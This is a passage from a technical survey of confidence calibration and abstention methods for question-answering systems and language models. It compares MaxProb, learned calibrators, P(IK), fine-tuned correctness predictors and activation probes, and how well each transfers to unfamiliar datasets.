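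The calibrator trained on Natural Questions seems to do better at 80% accuracy than over the whole ranking, which AUROC measures. Its fullest version improves on MaxProb's AUROC by 7.9 points on familiar datasets (71.5 to 79.4) and by 5.4 on unseen ones (66.7 to 72.1), so about two-thirds of the gain carries over. The embedding alone reaches 69.4 on unseen datasets and the older features reach 69.2, a difference within the variation between training runs. But with HotpotQA in the training set, the whole gain of 12.3 points carries over to unseen datasets.

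The coverage figures should not be compared with those from 2020. At 57.6% coverage and 80% accuracy, BERT answers at least 46% of all the test questions correctly. But based on the accuracies measured in 2020, it would average at most 43.5% over these four datasets, even with HotpotQA's easier, unfiltered questions. So either the questions were easier for the model than those in the 2020 test, or the model was better. The paper doesn't give BERT's accuracy on each dataset, so only comparisons within the table are safe.

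### When the system has to find its own passage

Zhang and colleagues also tested open retrieval, where the user supplies only a question. They trained the calibrators on the training questions of Natural Questions and tested them on its test questions, so these results don't measure transfer to another domain.

DPR, one of the two answering systems, retrieves 100 passages and picks an answer from one of them. It answered 41.0% of questions correctly. With the product of its raw passage and answer scores as the confidence score, coverage at 80% accuracy was 10.4%. Normalizing the scores across the competing passages and answers raised coverage to 28.9%. Adding two embeddings, one of the question and passage and one of the tokens at the start and end of the answer, raised it only to 30.5%, so most of the gain came from normalization.

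The other system, T5-small, generates answers without retrieving any text and was right on 25.5% of questions. Giving the calibrator an embedding of the question raised T5's coverage from 10.4% to 11.3%. T5's calibrator was 91.6% accurate at predicting whether an answer was right, compared with 77.3% for DPR's, but always predicting "wrong" for T5 would have been 74.5% accurate. DPR could still answer nearly three times as many questions at the required accuracy, because more of its answers were right to begin with.

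### Hard questions or recognizable datasets

Passage length seemed to help the 2020 calibrator mainly by indicating which dataset a question came from. An embedding may also identify the dataset rather than show which questions are hard.

Embeddings contain information about which dataset an example came from. Zhang and colleagues plotted embeddings from SQuAD and HotpotQA using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. A straight line could almost divide the two datasets, but right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

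A calibrator could improve the results by recognizing datasets, even when all the test datasets are new. The unseen questions are pooled from four datasets of very different difficulty. A calibrator that gives low scores to any text unlike SQuAD might rank SearchQA questions last, which would raise coverage even if it couldn't tell hard SearchQA questions from easy ones. Separate results for each dataset would show how much of the gain comes from this, but the paper reports only pooled results.

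One ablation trains the calibrator without the answering model's confidence score, answer or internal representations. Its features come instead from an ordinary BERT that was not trained to answer questions. This BERT reads the question and passage, and the calibrator uses its final-layer vector for the [CLS] token, a marker placed at the start of every input. The calibrator's training labels still show which questions the answering model got wrong.

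On unseen datasets, the version with ordinary BERT had an AUROC of 62.6 when trained with HotpotQA and 67.8 when trained with Natural Questions, compared with 64.1 and 69.4 for the embedding from the answering model. Ordinary BERT achieved about nine-tenths of that embedding's gain over chance, which is an AUROC of 50. The embedding therefore mostly contributes information about the input, such as its topic, style or difficulty, and very little that is specific to how the answering model processed it. The ablation can't show whether the useful information is the input's difficulty or the dataset it came from, because the text reveals both.

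It is unclear whether the ordinary BERT gives better coverage than the answering model's embedding, because the paper reports conflicting figures for the latter. For the calibrator trained with Natural Questions, the ordinary BERT gives 57.6% coverage on unseen datasets. The answering model's embedding gives 54.3% in the paper's main results but 59.3% in its appendix.

The most informative test uses SQuAD-Adv, which adds misleading sentences to SQuAD passages. All its questions come from SQuAD, so recognizing the dataset helps a calibrator little. With a calibrator trained on SQuAD-Adv examples, coverage at 80% accuracy rose from 25.4% with the older features to 37.3% with the fullest set. When the researchers instead trained the calibrator on 6,000 questions from the six ordinary datasets, coverage rose only from 24.7% to 27.5%, less than a quarter of the earlier gain, and AUROC was 55.1,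 barely better than chance. Those six datasets included SQuAD, so only the misleading sentences were new.

The embedding evidently contains some trace of the misleading sentence, but the calibrator needs labelled examples to learn what it means. The gain on familiar data may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers split the examples at random and questions about the same passage could appear in both training and test data. On SQuAD 2.0, where some passages don't contain the answer, the calibrator kept 3.3 of the 4.2 points gained under the same kind of shift.

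These results suggest that the calibrator learns mostly about broad types of text. What it learns can transfer to new datasets that differ from one another in similar ways, but it helps little with a new cause of error inside a familiar dataset.

*Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* instead uses features that describe how the answering model relied on the text. Its main method hides different words of the input and records how the prediction changes, to estimate how much each word mattered. It then adds up these estimates by type of word, such as proper nouns in the question. The totals can help identify suspect answers, such as one that hardly depends on the names in the question.

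With 500 labelled examples from SQuAD-Adv, a calibrator using these features scored 83.9 on the area under the curve of answer quality against coverage. The seven older features gave 76.8, and a version with the same word types but without the estimated weights gave 77.4. The gains over the seven features were much smaller on TriviaQA (2.1 points) and HotpotQA (1.4 points). These results are better evidence that a calibrator can detect errors within one dataset, but the developer needs labelled examples from that dataset. According to the paper, a calibrator trained on one new domain can transfer to another only "in some cases".

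### Later calibrators for language models

*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes the recent method most similar to the 2021 one. It averages a language model's internal activations over the tokens of its answer, then trains a random forest on that average and the model's own probability for the answer to predict whether the answer is right. The team tested six models on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, calls to software tools and summaries of scientific papers. They scored each estimator by its usefulness relative to a perfect one, which gets 1, averaged over different relative penalties for errors and abstentions. The best version of the method scored 0.83 on MMLU and 0.88 on tool calls, compared with 0.79 and 0.78 for the best method that only recalibrated the model's own probability.

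On tool calls, most versions did better with 25 training examples than the recalibration methods did with 1,000. The forest is also fast, taking 0.00007 seconds for an answer that took one model 15.75 seconds to generate. But Subramani and colleagues evaluated the method within each task, so their results don't show whether a forest trained on one task would work on another.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) caution in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that a predictor can score well without any information about which facts a model has learnt. If the model is good at science and bad at history, for example, the predictor only needs to recognize history questions. In many subject areas of the ParaRel dataset, LLaMA-3-8B answered nearly all or nearly none of the questions correctly, so the subject alone was a strong predictor. Seo and colleagues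 estimate the size of this shortcut and subtract it from the predictor's total performance. They conclude that existing methods depend heavily on such shortcuts, and that the shortcuts fail on unfamiliar data. In the 2021 ablation with an ordinary BERT, a rough version of the same comparison, little performance also remained beyond the shortcut.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested transfer to an unseen dataset. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict whether a model's response was right from the question, the full response and the model's name. The predictor was trained on eight language models' responses to MMLU questions. On TriviaQA, it had an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.895 for a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself and 0.839 for P(True). Since all the test questions came from TriviaQA, recognizing which dataset a question came from cannot explain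 how well the predictor ranked the responses.

The confidence values themselves transferred less well. The average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. Refitting the scores on 5% of the TriviaQA data, or about 700 labelled answers, reduced the gap to 0.031 without changing the ranking. Without those labels, a developer could rank answers well but could not set a reliable confidence threshold.

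This predictor is an 8-billion-parameter language model, so it can use its own knowledge to check the answer, which decision trees on an averaged embedding cannot do. In tests on MMLU, showing the predictor the chosen answer as well as the question raised its accuracy by 7 points. Xiao and colleagues attribute this gain to subject knowledge, which should remain useful on a new dataset as long as the predictor knows that subject too. Reading the full text is not enough by itself, since another calibrator that does so did worse than MaxProb in a comparison on 17 datasets.

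*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) applied predictors trained on TriviaQA or *Jeopardy!* questions to a harder test, the biomedical questions in BioASQ. The training method that had an advantage on familiar data lost it on BioASQ, which the paper attributes to signs of correctness that are specific to a domain.

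## A test of learned abstention against plain softmax confidence on 17 datasets

Calibrators beat MaxProb in most of the experiments so far, but *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) reached a less favourable conclusion. It compared MaxProb with five alternatives on 17 datasets, and none of the five beat it "consistently and considerably". MaxProb is also called maximum softmax probability, after the function that turns a network's final scores into probabilities.

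### Three tasks and five alternatives to MaxProb

Six of the datasets are the question answering datasets from the 2020 experiment, again with SQuAD as the source domain. Seven test natural language inference, where a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The other four test duplicate detection, where a model predicts whether two sentences mean the same thing. The researchers trained BERT-base separately on six source datasets: three for inference, two for duplicate detection, and SQuAD. They tested each model on new examples from its source dataset and on other datasets for the same task.

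Two of the alternatives don't use a calibrator. One is test-time dropout, as in the 2020 experiment, with either 10 or 30 runs. The other is label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence by training the model to give the correct label a probability slightly below 1 and spread the remainder over the other labels. Varshney and colleagues did not apply label smoothing to question answering because they knew of it only as a method for classification.

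The three calibrators all learn from held-out examples of the source dataset, which the researchers marked according to whether the model had answered correctly:

- The classification calibrator is a random forest that predicts "right" or "wrong". For question answering, it uses the same kinds of features as the 2020 calibrator.
- The regression calibrator is a random forest with the same features, but it predicts a number between 0 and 1.
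- The full-text calibrator is a second BERT-base model, which reads the whole input text instead of a list of features.

The regression calibrator's target is 0.5 + MaxProb/2 if the answer was right and 0.5 − MaxProb/2 if it was wrong. With a MaxProb of 0.9, a right answer gets a target of 0.95 and a wrong one gets 0.05. With a MaxProb of 0.2, the targets are 0.60 and 0.40. The calibrator therefore learns most from answers with a high MaxProb, whether right or wrong, and little from answers with a low one.

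For inference and duplicate detection, the forests also receive the label that the model predicted. This helped a great deal on DNLI, a dataset of sentences from dialogue. The model was right on 94% of the pairs it labelled entailment and 91% of those it labelled contradiction, but only 76% of those it labelled neutral. By learning to assign lower confidence to neutral predictions, the classification calibrator reduced AURC on new DNLI examples from 7.36 to 3.88. On outside datasets, it reduced AURC only from 53.59 to 52.35, so most of the gain was specific to DNLI.

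### Small gains outside the source domain

For question answering, the paper's appendix gives one average over the five outside datasets and no separate figures for each:

| Abstention rule | AURC on SQuAD | Average AURC on the five outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 6.71 | 46.73 |
| Dropout, 10 runs | 6.06 | 44.56 |
| Dropout, 30 runs | 6.00 | 44.35 |
| Classification calibrator | 6.15 | 45.93 |
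| Regression calibrator | 6.25 | 45.94 |
| Full-text calibrator | 14.72 | 60.31 |

Every method except the full-text calibrator did better than MaxProb in both columns. The two forests gained about 0.8 points on the outside datasets, and dropout gained up to 2.4. Some of dropout's gain may come from better answers, since combining several runs can change the prediction itself. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately.

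Varshney and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.08 points of AURC outside the source domain, compared with 0.28 for dropout on the inference datasets within it. The 0.28 is the gain from 10-run dropout, averaged across the three inference models. They don't specify which methods or datasets the 0.08 covers, and it is hard to match with their tables. Outside the source domain, 30-run dropout did change the inference models' average AURC by 0.08, but this was an increase, so it did worse than MaxProb.

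The 0.08 is a poor summary of the two forest calibrators. Both had a lower average AURC than MaxProb on outside data for all six source datasets. The mean improvement was small, at about 1.1 points, and the tables give no margins of error, but the direction was consistent.

The forests were less consistent elsewhere. Both did slightly worse than MaxProb on new examples from the two duplicate-detection datasets they had trained on. On adversarial datasets, which are designed to mislead models, most methods did worse than MaxProb in inference and duplicate detection, but all except the full-text calibrator did slightly better in question answering. The paper's conclusion therefore holds for all the tasks and settings taken together. In question answering alone, the forests beat MaxProb every time, so the case against them there is that their gains were small.

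### Why reading the full text made things worse

The 2020 model, also BERT-base trained on SQuAD, got about 61% of questions wrong on average over the five outside datasets. If the 2022 model was about as accurate, a random ordering of its answers would have an AURC of about 61, so the full-text calibrator's 60.31 would be hardly better than chance. On SQuAD, a random ordering would have an AURC of about 19. The calibrator did better than that, but its AURC was still more than twice MaxProb's.

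Varshney and colleagues suggest that correctness is hard to learn directly from the text because the embeddings of inputs the model gets right usually don't differ much from those of inputs it gets wrong. The forests have an easier task because they receive the probabilities and, for classification tasks, the predicted label. The paper does not test this hypothesis, but the heavy overlap between right and wrong answers in the 2021 embedding plot is consistent with it.

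The lack of probabilities alone could explain the full-text calibrator's failure. When Kamath and colleagues removed all five probabilities from their calibrator, it did far worse than MaxProb, even though it still had the two lengths. Varshney and colleagues did not try giving the full-text calibrator the model's probability as well as the text, which would show how much of the failure was due to the missing probabilities.

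The 2021 calibrators beat MaxProb with an embedding alone, but they had trained on two datasets and were tested on a pool of several, where recognizing the dataset can improve the ranking. The full-text calibrator had seen only its source dataset and was tested on one dataset at a time, so recognizing the dataset could not help it. Although this calibrator failed, Xiao and colleagues' much larger predictor, which read the response as well as the full text, ranked answers well on a single unseen dataset.

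### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The results disagree partly because the papers emphasize different measures. The best-known result from 2020 is a 7.8-point gain in coverage at 80% accuracy, while the 2022 paper reports only AURC. In AURC, the same 2020 gain is 2.07 points, and the calibrator trained only on SQuAD gains 1.27. The classification calibrator's 0.80-point gain on outside questions in 2022 looks less like a contradiction when compared with these figures.

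The same number of AURC points can mean different things in the two tests, though, because the outside questions were much harder than the 2020 mixture. Based on the 2020 model's accuracy, a perfect confidence score would have an average AURC of about 26 on the outside datasets. The classification calibrator closed about 4% of the gap between MaxProb and that perfect score. In 2020, the calibrator trained only on SQuAD closed 12% of the gap on the mixture, so the results still differ after accounting for difficulty.

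The composition of the test probably explains much of it. Varshney and colleagues averaged their results over outside datasets, without mixing in source questions. Consistent with this, MaxProb's AURC was 46.73, close to the 44.13 that Xie and Wang measured on target questions alone and more than twice the 20.54 on the 2020 mixture. This can also be checked against the 2022 revision of a related paper, *Towards Improving Selective Prediction Ability of NLP Systems* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2020), which reports results for outside datasets one by one. Its MaxProb figure for a model trained on MRPC and tested only on QQP, the other duplicate-detection dataset, is 40.46, the same as in the 17-dataset comparison.

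Testing each dataset alone removes the main advantage of the 2020 calibrator, which was ranking familiar questions above doubtful unfamiliar ones. If a calibrator lowers the score of every TriviaQA question by the same amount, the AURC on TriviaQA alone doesn't change. In a mixture with SQuAD, the same adjustment can prevent many errors.

The training data also differed, since the 2022 calibrators were trained only on source data, while the best 2020 calibrator was also trained on data from a known outside domain. The table below combines the question-answering results. For 2022, it uses the classification calibrator. The 2020 results on unmixed questions come from the test that varied the mixture's proportions and changed the calibrator's training data to match.

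| Year | Calibrator trained on | Tested on | Reduction in AURC compared with MaxProb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | SQuAD | SQuAD | Close to 0 |
| 2022 | SQuAD | SQuAD | 0.56 |
| 2020 | Known outside domain | Target domain | Close to 0 |
| 2022 | SQuAD | Outside datasets | 0.80 |
| 2020 | SQuAD | Half SQuAD, half target | 1.27 |
| 2020 | SQuAD and known outside domain | Half SQuAD, half target | 2.07 |

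The two studies share only one condition, training and testing on SQuAD, where both found little or no gain. Their main results don't contradict each other. Varshney and colleagues tested neither a mixture nor a calibrator with outside training data, so their results don't show that the 2020 method fails in the conditions it was designed for.

The gain on a single outside dataset isn't always small, however. The related paper also introduced a regression calibrator that accounts for how hard each held-out example was for the model to learn. To measure this, the researchers averaged the probabilities that the model gave to the correct label after each pass through the training data. An example that the model got right from early on counts as easy. The calibrator also received features such as the number of words that the two sentences share and whether they contain negations.

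Trained only on MRPC, this calibrator closed 13.9% of the gap between MaxProb and the best possible AURC on QQP, compared with 2.0% for the ordinary classification calibrator. On MNLI, an inference dataset, the improvement was only 2.2%. The paper changed both the features and the training target, so it is unclear how much the difficulty scores contributed. It also tested only inference and duplicate detection. Still, the results show that a calibrator trained only on source data can sometimes improve the ranking within an unfamiliar dataset.

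### The gain that remains unexplained

The mixture explains why a calibrator can help, but not how the 2020 calibrator learnt to help when it was trained only on SQuAD. That calibrator raised coverage at 80% accuracy by 5.4 points. If the gain came from ranking SQuAD questions above outside ones, the calibrator must have learnt to do this without seeing any outside questions.

Passage length is one possible explanation. A decision tree can only split at lengths that occur in its training data, so a forest trained on SQuAD treats a 750-token passage like the longest passages in SQuAD. If the model made more errors on those long passages, the forest would lower the scores of most TriviaQA and SearchQA questions together. This would help in a mixture but do little on either dataset alone, which matches the table.

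The results with dropout make it less likely that passage length explains the whole gain. In 2020, a calibrator trained only on SQuAD, using passage length and the dropout features, covered 58.4% of questions at 80% accuracy, 0.9 points more than averaging the dropout runs without a calibrator. If passage length had supplied most of the original 5.4-point gain, it should have added more here, unless averaging had already lowered the scores of questions from outside SQuAD. At 90% accuracy, however, the calibrator added more, raising coverage from 29.6% to 34.3%.

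Better ranking within SQuAD may account for another part. The 2022 classification calibrator reduced AURC on SQuAD by 0.56, and most of the questions a system answers at 80% accuracy on the mixture come from SQuAD. But the 2020 calibrator gained almost nothing when tested on SQuAD alone, so this explanation fits the 2022 study better than the 2020 one.

Kamath and colleagues broke down the answered questions by domain only for the calibrator that had also trained on outside data. The same breakdown for the SQuAD-only calibrator would help separate these explanations. If that calibrator answered more SQuAD questions and fewer outside ones than MaxProb at the same coverage, it must have learnt something that distinguishes the domains. If the proportions stayed the same, the gain must come from better ranking within each domain.

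### When a learned rule is worth its labels

A calibrator is most useful when a single threshold must work for both familiar and unfamiliar questions. Labels for held-out source questions are the easiest to get, because a developer who trained the answering model usually has some already. In the 2020 experiment, these labels alone provided about two-thirds of the gain in coverage at both 80% and 90% accuracy, so collecting outside labels makes sense if the developer needs the remaining third.

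When nearly all the questions come from one domain, MaxProb ranks them about as well as these calibrators do, even if the domain is new. The developer still needs some labelled questions from a new domain to choose a safe threshold, but a calibrator is unlikely to add much. If there are as many as 2,000 labelled questions from the target domain, adding them to the answering model's training data works better than training a calibrator on them. In the 2020 experiment, adding them gave an AURC of 16.35 on the mixture with MaxProb as the score, compared with 17.87 for the calibrator.

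A developer with no labels but plenty of computing power can try averaging over dropout runs, which beat MaxProb in question answering both on the 2020 mixture and on the outside datasets in 2022. This advantage may not carry over to other tasks. For two of the three inference models, averaging 30 dropout runs did slightly worse than MaxProb on outside data and took 30 times the computation.

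## Language models trained to predict whether they know the answer

MaxProb is harder to use when a model writes its answers freely. BERT picked a stretch of the passage, so each candidate answer had its own probability. A language model divides its probability among all the ways of wording an answer, so "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability even though both are right. Every extra word also lowers the answer's probability, even if it adds nothing doubtful. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) tested perplexity, a version of MaxProb that corrects for length, on exam questions with the answer options removed. Perplexity was generally a poor guide to which answers were right. MaxProb worked well on multiple-choice questions and improved as models became more capable, but perplexity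 didn't show the same improvement on open questions.

Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to get a confidence score from the model. They can ask the model about its answer, train it to output a score, or train a small classifier on its internal activations.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied two such scores in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The first, P(True), is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer it wrote is true. P(True) needs no training, but without worked examples in the prompt, most scores were close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Models of every size judged smaller models' answers more accurately than their own, perhaps because a model's own mistakes look plausible to it.

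P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. It depends only on the question, so a system can decline before computing an answer. But all answers to the same question get the same score, so P(IK) can't distinguish a correct guess from an incorrect one.

To train P(IK), the researchers asked the model TriviaQA questions without passages, sampled 30 answers to each, and graded them. If, for example, 20 of the 30 were right, they put 20 copies of the question in the training set with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". They then added a new output to the model and fine-tuned the whole model to predict these labels. For this question, the training loss for a score p is −20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 2/3. Training thus pushes the score towards the share of sampled answers that are right.

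That share is an imperfect measure of knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time.

### From trivia to arithmetic, stories and code

The researchers trained P(IK) on TriviaQA alone and tested it on four other tasks: arithmetic, LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a story passage), writing Python functions, and GSM8k (school math word problems). For comparison, they trained a second version on TriviaQA and all of these tasks except GSM8k. They counted a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

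They report AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average of (p − c)², where p is the score and c is 1 for a known question and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and a system that always gives 0.5 gets 0.25. These are the results for the largest model, with 52 billion parameters:

| Test task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
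|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Training on trivia gave a better ranking on arithmetic than on trivia, but the Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times as high as after training on all four tasks. On LAMBADA, the ranking was weak and the Brier score was worse than that of a constant 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues attribute this to uniformly low scores. For example, if a model knows the answers to 65% of the questions and gives every question a score of 0.2, the Brier score is 0.65 × 0.8² + 0.35 × 0.2² = 0.43, almost exactly the figure in the table.

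Brier scores are hard to compare between tasks, because a good (low) score is easy to get on a task where the model usually fails. The researchers give this warning about GSM8k, where the model got most problems wrong.

Neither version was trained on GSM8k, so only its row shows whether varied training helps on an unseen task. AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752. However, one of the added training tasks was arithmetic, which is close to what GSM8k requires, so the gain may be due more to that similarity than to the variety of training tasks.

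The transferred scores were mostly too low, whereas BERT's MaxProb scores in the 2020 experiment were too high on unfamiliar questions. On GSM8k, however, the version trained on four tasks was overconfident, while the version trained only on trivia was mostly underconfident.

AUROC on LAMBADA, arithmetic and Python functions generally rose with model size across four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Kadavath and colleagues tested only the largest model on GSM8k because the problems were too hard for the others. All four were plain pretrained models, and they expected models with further training, such as chat models, to be less well calibrated.

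### Whether P(IK) measures the model's own knowledge

P(IK) also responded to changes in the prompt that were absent from its training. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model had a P(IK) of 18%. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised this to 78%. On GSM8k, partial solutions raised the score even when they were incorrect, though correct ones raised it more. If P(IK) reflected only how hard a topic is, it would not change this way, since the topic is the same with or without the article.

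But P(IK) could still be measuring how hard a question is for language models in general. To test this, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data on the TriviaQA questions that only one of them got right, 650 for model A and 826 for model B. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. Each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, but the differences were small, at about 0.06.

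*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* also reports training each model to predict the other's results. When trained to predict B's results, model B reached an AUROC of 0.872 and model A reached 0.846. When trained to predict A's results, both reached 0.863. Most of what the models learn from P(IK) training on TriviaQA therefore seems to apply to both. This matters more for the claim that models know what they know than for a developer who only wants to know when a model should decline, because a general estimate of difficulty is still useful as long as it stays accurate on the new questions.

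### Fine-tuning on a modest number of graded answers

Kapoor and colleagues trained a score that takes the proposed answer into account, like P(True). They used LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and the chat or instruction-following version of each. The training data was about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 datasets, with another 2,000 for rescaling the scores afterwards. They compared three methods:

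- A probe, here a small neural network, reads the activations of the model's last layer. The language model itself doesn't change.
- LoRA adds a small set of trainable weights to the language model, so its activations can change as well.
- LoRA with a prompt uses the same added weights but poses the task in words, as a multiple-choice question about whether the answer is correct.

The original model still writes the answers and the added weights only score them, so this is post-hoc selection, in which the model answers every question and low-scoring answers are then withheld. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000, and the benefit of more data tapered off after about 5,000.

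The main test was MMLU, which was not among the 16 training datasets. The researchers used its usual multiple-choice form and an open form without the options, for which GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the answers. Fine-tuning beat the untrained P(True) prompt on AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE). ECE is the average gap between mean score and accuracy across groups of answers with similar scores, weighted by group size.

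The same change can affect ECE and AUROC very differently. Averaged over the six models, adding a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions cut ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716.

### New subjects, formats and code

The 16 training datasets contained almost no social science, but LoRA with a prompt did about as well on MMLU's social science questions as on its other subjects. This is encouraging for a developer who can't collect graded answers in every field. But the language models' pretraining data presumably included plenty of social science, so the subject was new only to the confidence training.

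Models trained on open questions were also tested on scoring multiple-choice answers, and vice versa. LoRA with a prompt did almost as well when the format changed as when it stayed the same. Transfer from multiple-choice to open questions was harder, and the probe did not transfer well in that direction. Even when trained only on multiple-choice questions, LoRA with a prompt beat a probe trained on open ones.

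Programming was the furthest shift, because none of the 16 datasets contained code. The researchers asked three models to solve 62 easy problems from LeetCode, a site for coding practice, and ran tests to check the solutions:

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, untrained prompt | AUROC, fine-tuned | ECE, untrained prompt | ECE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 | 0.569 | 0.800 | 41.0% | 46.4% |
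| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.662 | 0.851 | 70.2% | 21.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.471 | 0.702 | 52.7% | 56.1% |

Fine-tuning improved the ranking for all three models but improved calibration for only one. LLaMA-2's AUROC of 0.800 is weak evidence because it depends on where two right answers rank among 60 wrong ones. The calibration errors, however, are too large to be explained by the small sample. Mistral 7B Instruct solved 21% of the problems, so scores that were too low could have produced an ECE of at most 21%. Its ECE was 56.1%, so its scores must have been mostly far too high. The same reasoning applies to LLaMA-2. The researchers had rescaled the scores using held-out data from the original datasets, and this correction didn't transfer to code.

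### Recognizing hard topics or checking the answer

As with the 2021 calibrator that used embeddings, a fine-tuned model could do well by learning which topics often get wrong answers. To measure how much this shortcut contributed, Kapoor and colleagues replaced every answer in the training data with a wrong one and kept the original labels. A question that the model had answered correctly was still labelled "correct", even though it now appeared with a wrong answer. The model could therefore learn which questions it tends to answer correctly, but not whether an answer fits its question. If fine-tuning only taught the model to recognize topics, the model trained on the altered data should have done as well as the original.

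The model trained on mismatched answers did significantly worse, but about as well as the probe. Recognizing hard questions therefore accounts for a good part of the performance, and checking the answer adds to it. How much checking adds is uncertain, because training on mismatched answers may itself do harm. The model learns that a wrong answer can be "correct", which prepares it less well for the test than seeing no answer. A version trained on questions alone would have been a cleaner comparison.

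Frozen activations also had little advantage over ordinary text features. On the open form of MMLU, classifiers trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings from models not used to answer the questions did about as well as the probe. Kapoor and colleagues also found that Mistral 7B predicted which of LLaMA-2 7B's answers were right with a higher AUROC than LLaMA-2 7B itself did. In the 2022 experiment, models still had a small advantage in predicting their own results. However, P(IK) is estimated without seeing an answer, while these predictors, like the later one by Xiao and colleagues, can check the answer against what they learned in training.

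### What a probe gains from reading the right token

The probe may have done poorly partly because of where it read the activations. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and one token. They compared probes at different tokens in free-form responses from four open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and their instruction-following versions). In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the signal of correctness was strongest at "Hartford", the token that determines whether the answer is correct. To find that token, they had to use a language model to extract the answer from each response.

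These AUROC values are for Mistral 7B Instruct, with each probe trained and tested on the same dataset. Winobias tests whether a model can identify which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to.

| Confidence score | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| P(True), read at the answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
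| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe at the end of the question is roughly a linear version of P(IK), since the model has not yet written anything. On TriviaQA, it did slightly better than the probe at the last token of the response, and probing at the answer token instead added another 9 points.

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each TriviaQA question and trained further probes to identify patterns in them. The probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions that drew more than 10 different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for identifying questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. A check based on agreement between samples would also miss these repeated mistakes.

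### A probe on a dataset it was not trained on

Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, using ten datasets that included trivia, common-sense reasoning, mathematics and the sentiment of film reviews. Most of the AUROC values were above 0.5, but the probes rarely did better on a new dataset than the lowest token score within the answer, which needs no training. This comparison weakens the support that the AUROC values seem to give to earlier claims that models have a general internal representation of truth.

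Two choices in the experiment favoured the probes, which makes the result more discouraging. For each test dataset, the researchers used the layer and token that worked best on that dataset, so the design drew on information from the target domain. They also reported whichever was larger, AUROC or 1 − AUROC, so a probe that tended to rank wrong answers above right ones, with an AUROC of 0.3, was scored as 0.7. This is reasonable for studying whether the activations contain a signal. However, a deployed system using that probe would tend to prioritise questions it gets wrong over those it gets right, and the developer would need labels from the new domain to notice.

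Some probes did outperform the token score on other datasets, mainly those requiring similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about film roles, which all test recall of facts, and among three datasets that test common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness instead of a universal one. They could not explain some patterns, such as why probes transferred better from TriviaQA to mathematics than from mathematics to TriviaQA.

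*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) found that probes for hallucination (unsupported output) didn't transfer between tasks where a model works from a supplied text. It suggested that each probe might have learned quirks of its own dataset, in which case training on many tasks should help, or that there might be no common signal to find. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) later tried training probes on a large and varied collection of datasets. It reports that such probes can generalize to unfamiliar data, and takes this as evidence for a shared representation of truthfulness.

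The two 2024 results are compatible because training a probe on one dataset does not favor a shared signal over one that is specific to that dataset and works better there. Training on varied data removes many of these local signals. A single-dataset probe is therefore a poor choice for unfamiliar questions, even if a shared signal exists. The 2022 results on GSM8k, where adding three training tasks raised P(IK)'s AUROC, are consistent with this.

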